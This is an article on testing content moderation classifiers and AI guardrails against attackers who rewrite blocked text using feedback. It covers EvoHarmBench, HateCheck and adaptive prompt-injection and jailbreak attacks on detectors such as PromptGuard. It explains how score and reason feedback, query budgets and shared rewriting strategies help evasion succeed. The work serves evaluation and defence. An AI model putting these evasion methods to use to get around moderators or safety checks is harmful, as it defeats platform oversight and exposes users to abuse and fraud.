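# Testing content moderation against attackers who rewrite harmful text in response to feedback

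## Moderation classifiers, evasive rewriting and two kinds of test

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online platform's rules and removing them, hiding them or passing them to a human reviewer. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) note in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that many large platforms do part of this work with text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. In tests of such systems, the "moderator" is a classifier or a language model with written instructions, and it either blocks a text or lets it pass.

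A person whose post gets blocked can reword it and try again. A moderation classifier that catches the first wording may miss a later one, but most evaluations test only the first.

### From a policy to a verdict

A moderator checks a text against a policy, the platform's statement of what it forbids. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The operator picks a threshold, and the moderator blocks every text that scores at or above it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and used a cutoff of 50% to convert its percentage scores into verdicts.

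The moderator can make two kinds of error. A missed harmful text is one that breaks the policy but passes anyway. A false alarm is a harmless text that the moderator blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless texts that are blocked. The invented counts below show one moderator's results at three thresholds on 200 harmful and 800 harmless texts.

| Threshold | Harmful texts blocked | Harmful texts missed | False alarms | Harmless texts passed | False-alarm rate |
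|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 64 | 736 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 8 | 792 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 70 more harmful texts but also blocks 152 more harmless ones. On a real platform, harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by much more than four to one, so each additional harmful post caught would come with more wrongful blocks. At the middle threshold, the classifier would wrongly block 80,000 of every million harmless posts.

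The threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, somebody has to build a better moderator, and moderators do differ a great deal. On the HateCheck texts, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly and 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, managed 9.0% and 86.6%. In counts, Perspective missed about 270 of 2,563 hateful texts and raised about 600 false alarms on 1,165 harmless ones, while SiftNinja missed about 2,330 and raised about 160. A lower threshold could not have rescued SiftNinja, because Röttger and colleagues already counted every rating except "no hate" as a block. (The harmless texts in HateCheck are deliberately awkward ones, so neither false-alarm rate says much about ordinary posts.)

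In the older method of building a policy into a moderator, staff turn the policy into guidelines, annotators label examples by those guidelines, and developers fine-tune a model on the labels, which means training an existing model further. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 24,783 labelled tweets for one version and 99,996 for another. If the policy changes, annotators may have to do a new round of labelling.

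With a prompted language model, the operator writes the policy into the model's instructions. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, gives two examples. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and labels posts safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats Perspective's retirement as one sign of the wider move to such systems.

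*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that language models are sensitive to a prompt's formatting, its length and the position of the relevant information, so a small edit to the policy in the prompt can change the verdict on the same text. An evaluator therefore has to record the exact prompt along with the model's name. Some operators read only the label and not a probability, so they have no threshold to adjust and can make the moderator stricter only by rewording the policy. The side effects of rewording are harder to predict than those of moving a threshold.

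### Evasive rewriting

An adversarial example is a text that someone has changed so that a classifier misclassifies it, while its meaning stays the same. Evasive rewriting is the case where the original text is harmful and the rewriter wants the classifier to let it pass.

Some rewrites alter a word's spelling or sound. Human readers can still work out the intended word, but the software receives an unfamiliar string of characters. Possible spelling changes depend on the script, so *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, had to adapt its spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Perspective's accuracy ranged from 68% to 89% on the five English spelling tests in HateCheck, but exceeded 95% on 11 of the other 13 tests that use hateful text.

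With coded vocabulary, members of a community give a term a meaning that outsiders do not know, and every word may be spelled correctly. Indirect phrasing needs no special vocabulary, since the writer leaves the reader to infer the harmful claim. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence of how hard indirect phrasing is to catch. In *Learning from the Worst*, they paid trained annotators to write texts that would fool a hate-speech classifier. Implicit or subtle abuse fooled it 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats. The annotators chose what to write, so these are not rates for hate speech in general.

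People do this outside laboratories too. In 2012 Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders. For *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor and colleagues collected 6.5 million posts from the communities that used them. For *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues tracked the spellings over time. Users had created 672 variants of 17 restricted tags. Of the 2.4 million posts that carried an original tag or a variant, 51% carried a variant but no original.

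Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's drift by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one spelling into another. More distant variants became more common over the years, and newcomers to the community drove the change. Twitter showed no comparable rapid growth over the same period, which is the best reason to connect the change with Instagram's ban.

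The ban may not be the only cause, since posts with more distant spellings also drew more likes, and an odd spelling can signal membership as well as evade a rule. The researchers also found variants by pattern-matching on the original tags, so they would have missed any code word that didn't resemble one. Instagram was restricting particular tags, which is a much cruder obstacle than a classifier. The study is good evidence that a community adapts to a restriction over months and years, but it does not follow individual users as they revise a blocked post.

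The theory of that second, quicker kind of adaptation goes back at least to work on spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier analysts had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. Real spammers have to experiment. In the set-up Lowd and Meek proposed, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit further messages, and learns each verdict. The attacker also has a cost function *a(x)*, which records how much a message *x* loses by departing from the ideal sales pitch. Write *c(x)* = 1 if the filter blocks *x* and *c(x)* = 0 if it passes. The attacker then wants a message that attains

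min *a(x)* over all *x* with *c(x)* = 0,

or in words, the passing message that gives up the least.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, with thresholds set so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate test mail. The attack never found a usable starting point in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Over half of the remaining runs ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, though typically after thousands of queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a broader family of classifiers and showed that an attacker can get close to the optimum without reconstructing the decision boundary. A secret threshold or policy is therefore weak protection if the attacker can keep trying.

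The spam experiments penalized the attacker one point for each word added or disguised. This measure doesn't work for abusive comments, because changing one word can remove the abuse and changing ten can leave it intact. Tests of content moderators need another way to check whether a rewritten comment is still abusive.

### One text, two tests

A static test uses a fixed set of texts. In an adaptive test, an attacker changes the texts in response to what the moderator does. In one example, the text is an abusive comment that an evaluator has filed as number 17, and the moderator has a threshold of 0.5.

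In the static test, the evaluator submits number 17 once. The moderator scores it 0.91 and blocks it. The evaluator records a success and goes on to number 18.

In the adaptive test, number 17 is a seed text, the starting point for rewriting. The attacker, who may be a person or a language model, rewords it and submits the new version. The moderator scores this version 0.84 and blocks it too. It also blocks the second rewrite, which scores 0.62, but the third scores 0.38 and passes, which makes it a bypass. A judge, again a person or a model, then compares the third rewrite with the original. The moderator has failed on number 17 if the abuse is still recognisable, but it was right to let the text pass if the attacker got through only by deleting the abuse.

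So the same moderator can pass a static test and fail an adaptive one on the same comment, and both results are correct. The static result covers only one wording, while the adaptive result also depends on the attacker's skill, on whether the attacker sees the score or only that the text was blocked, and on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Static tests have an advantage for comparing moderators because every moderator faces identical texts.

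Röttger and colleagues describe HateCheck as a static test. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then built 29 small tests, each aimed at one ability. Eighteen contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. Five annotators checked every case, and 3,728 remained. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

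A second design uses a fixed set of texts that people wrote to get past a moderator. Vidgen and colleagues had 20 annotators produce 41,255 entries over four rounds. For much of the work, the annotators typed a text, saw at once whether it had fooled the classifier, and adjusted. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on what they had collected and made it the next target. An entry fooled the classifier if it was hateful and passed, or harmless and was flagged. The share of entries that fooled the current target fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth, and was 36.6% over all rounds.

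This was an adaptive process while the annotators were working, though it was looser than the test on number 17 because they could write new texts and did not have to preserve the meaning of an old one. Once published, the collection became a fixed set, and *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists it among the static benchmarks.

Results from successive rounds show how quickly such a set stops revealing a classifier's weaknesses. On test texts from round one, the classifier that the annotators had been attacking scored 44.8 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that averages performance over hateful and harmless texts. Its successor, trained on other texts from that round, scored 90.2. But the successor scored only 66.1 on the texts that annotators then wrote against it, so an evaluator with only the round-one texts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly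 solved.

Results on HateCheck suggest the same thing. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth, yet annotators could still fool the fourth with more than a quarter of what they wrote. The two figures measure different things, since annotators were looking for hard cases. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hints they gave annotators targeted the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so the 95% may overstate the fourth classifier's performance.

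The remaining design keeps the loop running during the test, so each moderator faces rewrites made in response to its own verdicts. EvoHarmBench, built by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the fullest example for general content moderation. It starts with 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. These are a frozen set of the second kind, which language models continue to rewrite for twelve rounds against whichever moderator is under test. By the benchmark's own scoring, an average of 80.3% of the texts got past seven leading language models with their harmful meaning still recognisable.

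A year before EvoHarmBench, Przybyła and colleagues ran a live feedback loop against misinformation classifiers, using language models to rephrase texts, with a cap on queries meant to resemble a platform's limits. Jian and colleagues' claim that EvoHarmBench is, to the best of their knowledge, the first dynamic adversarial evaluation framework for content moderation systems is therefore generous. Its narrower and more interesting contribution is that the attacker has to find one rewriting instruction that works across a whole group of similar texts. Such an instruction is closer to a trick users could share than to a lucky rewording of one post.

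## What fixed test sets miss

Jian and colleagues also ran a static test with EvoHarmBench's posts, so their results show how much such a test can leave out. In this test, which they call a direct audit, they gave all 5,002 posts to the same seven language models exactly as users had written them. The models missed 38.4% of the posts on average, compared with 80.3% after the twelve rounds of rewriting.

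### The same posts before and after rewriting

The posts cover abuse, spam, pornography, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", which means advertising that steers customers to contacts outside the platform. Each moderator worked from the same instructions in both tests. The 80.3% is an average of what Jian and colleagues call ASR@Readable, where ASR stands for attack success rate. A rewrite counts as a success only if the moderator passes it and a judge gives it at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how recognisable the harm remains. (The judge is a language model too, and its scores are open to doubt.)

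The average moderator blocked about 3,080 posts in the direct audit and missed about 1,920. After attackers rewrote the posts, it missed about 4,020. Even if these include all 1,920 original misses, the moderator had blocked the other 2,100 before, so at least 68% of the posts it first blocked later got past it.

The table gives the percentage of posts that each moderator missed. The five columns on the right break down the result after rewriting.

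| Moderator | Direct audit | After 12 rounds | Abuse | Spam | Traffic diversion | Gambling and fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 | 65.8 | 82.0 | 97.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 79.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 | 72.4 | 81.6 | 71.2 | 94.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
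| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 91.7 |

The direct audit ranked the moderators in nearly the same order as the test with rewriting, with the same four at the bottom in the same sequence. But its scores were far from those after rewriting, and GPT-5.5's 5.4-point lead over Gemini in the direct audit disappeared once the attacker rewrote the text.

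The three leading models tie overall but are weak in different categories. GPT-5.5 missed 97.7% of the rewritten gambling and fraud posts, while Gemini missed 71.2%, but GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on pornography by 15 points. For an operator whose main problem is scams, the difference on gambling and fraud matters much more than the overall score.

Abuse was the hardest category to get past the moderators. Jian and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable categories are those where people already use flexible, coded language, which gives an attacker more room to rewrite. This is plausible, but they give no direct-audit results by category, so pornography and gambling may have been harder to catch before any rewriting. They also report no direct audit of the six smaller open models, which missed 91.2% on average after rewriting, so it is unclear how much of that figure the rewriting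 caused.

Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of about 22 posts each, and the attacker worked out one rewriting instruction, or strategy, for each cluster. ASR@Readable, averaged over the seven moderators, exceeded 80% in 139 clusters (61%).

It's safer not to rely on the list, in an appendix, of the ten most vulnerable clusters and their direct-audit results. The list shows some large contrasts, including a rise from 0% to 94.2%, but the most vulnerable pornography cluster on it is at 88.0%, below the 91.7% average for all pornography clusters. That is impossible if both figures describe the same runs.

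Neither headline figure estimates how often these models would miss harmful posts on a real platform. The 38.4% is pushed up because every post had already escaped a platform's moderation, which removed most of the easy cases.

The instructions to the moderators also matter, because they include repeated directions to pass a post when the evidence is insufficient. Jian and colleagues point out that leniency alone cannot explain the gap, since both tests used the same instructions. Leniency could still widen the gap, because a good rewrite hides the evidence the moderator is told to look for, so the benefit of the doubt helps a rewritten post more than an original one. Jian and colleagues report no run with stricter instructions, and no results on harmless posts that would show how many false alarms stricter instructions would cause.

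The 42-point difference also includes any gain from a single rewrite without feedback. The seven models date from around spring 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for later ones as of October. The levels in the table may therefore be out of date, though the pattern may still hold.

### Defences that had scored near zero

Researchers who defend language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections have run into the same problem, often with a larger gap. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot produces something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, and a model that reads the text for a user follows the instruction.

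*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks, using methods chosen to suit each defence. The methods included several kinds of automated search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Earlier tests had reported near-zero attack success against most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% with the new attacks.

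Four of the 12 are stand-alone detectors. They are the most similar to a content moderator because each is a separate system that reads a text and flags it or lets it through. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The attacker's search program submitted an injection, received the detector's confidence score and verdict, and revised the text. To succeed, an injection had to pass the detector and also work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the detector. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

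These detectors block prompt injections, which have to work on a machine. A harmful post has to be understood by people, so its author cannot use wording that only a machine would follow. The attacker also had plenty of computing power and saw a numerical score, which few platforms would show a user. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and explicitly did not try to measure how much effort it took. So the 90% does not predict how often someone with ten attempts and no score would get past a comment filter. It does show that a classifier with a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test set can still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts.

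### Forty selected cases

A more recent paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The agents did simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. The static test used five fixed kinds of injection on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six methods that revise the injection after each attempt, but covered only 40 cases because of the cost. The table shows the attacks' average success rate against Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

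| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Sandwiching | Prompting | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 3.5% | 12.5% |
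| RETA | Training | 2.9% | 2.9% |

He and colleagues chose the 40 cases from the 420 by taking ten from each type of work, using only cases where at least one fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. This selection can make a defence's failure rate higher on the 40 cases than on the full set, even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Suppose a third of all cases are vulnerable in this way, and a defence fails on 30% of the vulnerable cases and never on the others. With the same injections, it would fail on 10% of the full set and 30% of the selected cases.

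He and colleagues' own main comparison has this problem. They take the most successful attack on each defence and find that its success rate, averaged over the seven existing defences, rises from 21.7% to 41.8%. But the same measure also rises for the undefended model, from 46.2% to 57.5%, even though that model has no defence for an attacker to adapt to.

The averages in the table are more informative, because attacks on the undefended model succeed about equally often in both tests. PIGuard eliminated nine tenths of the successful attacks in the static test and none in the adaptive one, which is difficult to attribute to the choice of cases. The result is still not conclusive, because the effects of the easier cases and the different attack methods might cancel out for the undefended model. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects.

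The static test also failed to tell good defences apart. MELON, PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and RETA all scored between 2.9% and 3.9% on it, and between 2.9% and 33.8% under adaptive attack. In EvoHarmBench the static order mostly held up, but there even the best moderator missed almost a third of the posts. Once several systems score close to zero, the differences between them rest on a handful of texts. (RETA is He and colleagues' own defence, which they trained on injections from a simulated attacker, so its result needs an independent check.)

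Adaptive tests have a weakness too, since their results can conflict. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, yet it did worse than PromptGuard in He and colleagues' adaptive test. The two tests used different attackers and different models behind the detectors.

### Unfamiliar texts without an attacker

A moderator can do badly on new texts even when nobody is adapting to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.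 The smallest reported drop was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Every prompt was fixed in advance and each model was tested on it once, so these results are evidence about unfamiliar texts but not about attackers who use feedback.

Some of the reported drops arise partly because the public sets contain a larger share of harmless prompts than the new ones. Young's counts of prompts by source do not add up to his total, but his results imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that passes almost everything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so it scores far higher on the public set.

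LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but if it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets, its detection of harmful prompts fell only from about 22% to 19%. The same calculation gives a fall from about 91% to 30% for Qwen3Guard-8B and from about 83% to 44% for Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. Detection therefore fell sharply for the strong models, while some weak models already detected so few harmful prompts that their rates could not fall much further.

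Young suggests that developers may have trained the models on the public prompts, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. Part of the drop may also reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful. One of the new prompts he prints is an ordinary question about how to protect against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information, and many policies would allow it. Young wrote the new prompts himself in styles he expected to succeed, the set is small, and the study is a single-author preprint, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the size of the drop.

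### Sampling old evasions and searching for new ones

A fixed test set contains only texts that have already been written. Any evasive posts in it got past an earlier moderator, often a different system from the one being tested, so they may not get past the new one. The posts in EvoHarmBench had all evaded a platform's moderation, yet the seven language models blocked 61.6% of them on average.

An attacker looks for the errors of the moderator that is actually in place. Write *R(x)* for all the rewordings of a text *x* that keep its harmful meaning, and let *c* be 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, as in the spam example. A static test checks *c(x)* for each text in the set and reports how often it is 0. An attacker succeeds on *x* if it can find

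any *y* in *R(x)* with *c(y)* = 0.

Suppose an abusive comment has 1,000 harmful rewordings and the moderator blocks 980 of them. A test set that includes one of the 1,000 at random will record a correct block 98% of the time. An attacker needs only one of the other 20 and can use each verdict to decide what to try next. The 98% accurately measures how the moderator handles a typical rewording, but not how easily an attacker can find one that gets through.

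The problem gets worse as a test set ages, because developers study published sets and may train on them or on similar texts until the known evasions stop working. This happened with the classifiers in *Learning from the Worst* within four rounds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence built around known examples has to generalise to new ones, while real attackers will deliberately move away from the known examples. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

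An adaptive test does not necessarily raise the miss rate for every text. In EvoHarmBench, average miss rates rose, but each cluster of texts shares one strategy, so a clumsy rewrite could lose a post's meaning or get it blocked when the original wording had passed.

### What a fixed set still does well

A static test takes far fewer model calls than an adaptive one. A direct audit of EvoHarmBench takes 5,002 calls to the moderator. The published procedure rewrites every post in every round, so twelve rounds take about 60,000 moderator calls, plus as many rewrites and as many judgments of meaning. In He and colleagues' study, one of the adaptive methods could make up to 200 attempts per case, so testing all 420 cases at that limit would have taken 84,000 runs for each defence.

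A fixed test set is repeatable. Another laboratory can submit the same texts next year, and any change in the result won't be due to the texts. With an adaptive test, a different result may come from a change in the moderator or from a better attacker. A fixed set is therefore the natural check after a routine update, when the operator wants to know whether anything has stopped working.

Fixed texts are also better for diagnosing why a moderation system fails. A bad score on HateCheck's spelling tests suggests that the system handles altered spellings poorly. If an attacker evades the system by changing the spelling, phrasing and apparent topic together, testers may not be able to tell which change mattered.

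An evaluator also needs fixed harmless texts to measure false alarms. All of the posts in both EvoHarmBench tests are harmful, so a moderator that blocked everything would score a perfect 0%. Users who write harmless posts are not searching for the moderator's mistakes, so a representative sample of their posts is the right test.

### The error rates that platforms publish

According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires platforms in the European Union to publish transparency reports that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). Most services report at least once a year, and very large platforms twice.

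It is unclear whether those error rates come from fixed samples. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the law does not specify which posts a platform should measure accuracy on or what counts as a correct decision. They add that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one class is rare. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a moderator that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate.

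A platform could therefore measure its accuracy with an old test set, a fresh sample of recent posts, or the share of its decisions that it reverses on appeal. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts advised Facebook in 2019 not to use reversals as its only public measure of accuracy. They wanted it to publish precision, the share of blocked posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that get blocked.

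The choice matters especially for evasive posts. A fresh sample would include some of the rewordings that real users had got past the moderator, and reviewers would count them as errors if they recognised them. A rate based on users' appeals against removals would leave them out, because users don't appeal when their harmful posts stay up.

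## Specifying the attacker and assembling the texts

The result of an adaptive test depends on both the moderator and the attacker, so an evaluator has to describe the attacker before the test begins. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on AI systems by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In slides for NIST, Vassilev counts query access as a capability, separate from knowledge. This distinction matters for moderation because a spammer can submit thousands of posts without knowing anything about the model that screens them.

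### What the attacker sees

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. *Label Forensics* (2025), which studies how an outside investigator can work out what a classifier's labels mean, strictly defines the narrowest kind of access as submitting sentences and receiving only labels, without confidence scores or probabilities. A user whose post is removed gets much the same limited feedback.

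Scores help an attacker choose which rewrite to develop. In the earlier example, the score for comment number 17 fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after the first rewrite and to 0.62 after the second. An attacker who sees these scores knows that the second rewrite made far more progress than the first, and can build on it. With only the verdicts, the attacker would know that all three versions were blocked, but not which one to develop.

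A written reason can help an attacker more than a score, because the attacker may learn from it which words gave the text away. EvoHarmBench instructs its moderators to briefly justify each verdict, and Jian and colleagues pass these justifications to the language model that revises the attacker's strategy. They say the design closely mimics how real users deal with moderation systems, but platform users don't usually get to read a moderator's reasoning about their wording. They report no run without the justifications, so it is unclear how much of the 80.3% average success rate depends on them.

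In the European Union, a platform that removes or demotes a post must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, why the post breaks it, and any use of automated means. It need only be as precise as is reasonably possible, so one user may learn that a comment broke the rule on insults while another learns which phrase broke it. The duty does not extend to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform does not have to give an organised spammer any explanation.

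### How many attempts the attacker gets

Przybyła and colleagues set their query limit with real platforms in mind. Earlier methods of fooling misinformation classifiers sometimes sent several thousand queries to alter one text, and a platform would probably have blocked the sender long before that. They allowed their own system, TREPAT, 50 queries per text and also tried limits of 10, 100 and 250.

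Platforms do not disclose how many posts they accept from one user. Przybyła and colleagues estimate 10 to 100 a day, citing help pages from Simplified and Buffer, two companies that sell social-media tools. This evidence is thin, and it covers posts of any kind, whereas a platform might well suspend an account after far fewer blocked posts. A daily limit is also different from a limit per text. A user allowed 10 posts a day would need five days to make 50 attempts at one text, while a user allowed 100 could make that many attempts at two texts every day.

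The study covered four kinds of misinformation. The table gives the share of texts on which TREPAT changed the decision of a fine-tuned BERT classifier within 50 queries. One version of the attacker made small changes, and the other rewrote the texts more freely.

| Task | Type of text | Average length | Small changes | Freer rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Single sentence | 24 words | 38.7% | 56.3% |
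| Fact-checking | Claim with evidence | 41 words | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | Twitter thread | 320 words | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | News article | 709 words | 18.5% | 30.0% |

Freer rewriting succeeded more often partly because it preserved less of the original meaning. On propaganda sentences, the successful rewrites averaged 0.54 on an automatic 0-to-1 measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.71 for the small changes. Success also depended on the classifier. On fact-checking, freer rewriting changed 79.0% of decisions by an older type of neural network and 56.5% of those by a two-billion-parameter Gemma model.

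Short texts were easier to get past moderation, partly because 50 queries are few for a news article. An older method that replaces individual words used all 50 queries on every article and never changed a decision.

Many rewrites succeeded well before the 50-query limit, so some would have succeeded even under a much lower one. With freer rewriting, the attacker used an average of 25.3 queries on each fact-checking text. If every failed attempt used all 50, the successful ones took about 12 on average. The same calculation gives about 7 for propaganda, 11 for news articles and 18 for rumours.

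For the other limits, Przybyła and colleagues report only a combined score for changed decisions and similarity to the original, averaged over all tasks and classifiers. TREPAT clearly beat the older methods at limits from 10 to 100. A method designed for unlimited queries showed its advantage only at 250. An evaluator who wants results for several limits could run one long test and note when each bypass occurred, but an attacker built for 250 attempts may make poor use of its first ten, so it is safer to test the low limit separately.

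A limit that is too low can also make the moderator look more robust than it is, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which tests search rankers and similar systems, warns. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that fails after a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as truly secure. This standard is reasonable for judging the moderator alone, but if a platform also restricts repeated posting, its operator will want to know how the two defences work together.

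EvoHarmBench gives the attacker twelve rounds, a limit not modelled on any platform. Scoring the starting strategy takes one more pass, so the moderator reads at least 13 rewrites of each text. Over 5,002 texts, that makes 65,026 queries per moderator, compared with about 60,000 for the rounds alone. This assumes that the program reuses each strategy's results in the next round. If it rewrites and scores the texts again, as the published algorithm seems to imply, the total is 25 passes, or about 125,000 queries.

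A determined user could easily make 13 attempts at one text. But the attacker in EvoHarmBench learns from a cluster of about 22 posts at a time, so it can draw on roughly 284 verdicts, with reasons, to develop each strategy. Someone posting 10 times a day would need four weeks to collect that many, while a group with 22 accounts would need 13 posts from each.

### What the attacker knows and has to achieve

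Almost any attacker can read a platform's public rules, but some have more information. Przybyła and colleagues mention attackers who learn from a history of attempts against the same classifier, and others who can run their own copy of a filter because it is openly available. An attacker with a copy has no query limit, so an operator who uses an open model should test against an attacker who has practised on it.

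A test can also give the attacker knowledge by accident. In EvoHarmBench, the attacker model does not receive the moderator's instructions, but the judge does. Jian and colleagues pass the judge's explanations to the attacker along with the moderator's reasons, so parts of a policy that is supposed to be hidden could reach the attacker.

Success should be defined as the specific error that the attacker wants. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tests a model that chooses between listed options, separates attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer from those that aim for any wrong answer. Evading a moderator is the first kind, because the attacker wants a harmful text to pass. Przybyła and colleagues counted any change in the classifier's decision as a success, which seems to include making it reject a reliable article, even though that doesn't help someone trying to publish misinformation.

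*Antares-Smaug* also counts success only over items the model gets right before any changes, so the attacker gets no credit for items the model already got wrong. Jian and colleagues count success over all the texts, including those the moderator had already missed in the direct audit.

The table gives two complete specifications. The budgets are assumptions based on the range of 10 to 100 posts a day, with 20 accounts for the spammer. An operator who knows the platform's real limits should use them instead.

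| | Ordinary user | Organised spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one blocked comment published | Find one strategy that works for a batch of 25 adverts |
| Feedback | Verdict and the rule that the comment broke | Verdict only |
| Budget | 10 attempts in one day | 2,000 attempts in one day, spread over 20 accounts |
| Knowledge | Public rules | Public rules and a record of earlier attempts, but no copy of the moderator |
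| Rewriter | A language model that sees only this comment's history | A language model that sees the whole batch's history |
| Success | The comment passes and readers still recognise the abuse | Held-out adverts pass and readers can still find the seller |
| Texts counted | Comments that the moderator blocked as first written | Adverts that the moderator blocked as first written |

The spammer's success depends on held-out texts because a strategy that works only on the adverts used to develop it is of little use to a business. EvoHarmBench's attacker works on batches, as the spammer does, but its number of attempts at each text is closer to the ordinary user's, and it reads explanations that neither of them would see.

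### Collecting seed texts

The texts an attacker starts from should depend on the kind of attacker being specified. An ordinary user starts with a comment the moderator has just blocked, so plainly worded abuse is a suitable seed text. The seed texts in EvoHarmBench are different, because their writers had already disguised them and got them past a moderator.

Jian and colleagues took user-reported posts from e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms. A language model screened them and kept those that showed signs of deliberate evasion. Five professional moderators then labelled the remaining posts, with two labelling each post independently and a third checking the result. They recorded the harm category, the meaning in plain words and how the writer had disguised it. The final set has about 1,000 posts in each of the five categories, regardless of how common each kind of harm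 is on the platforms.

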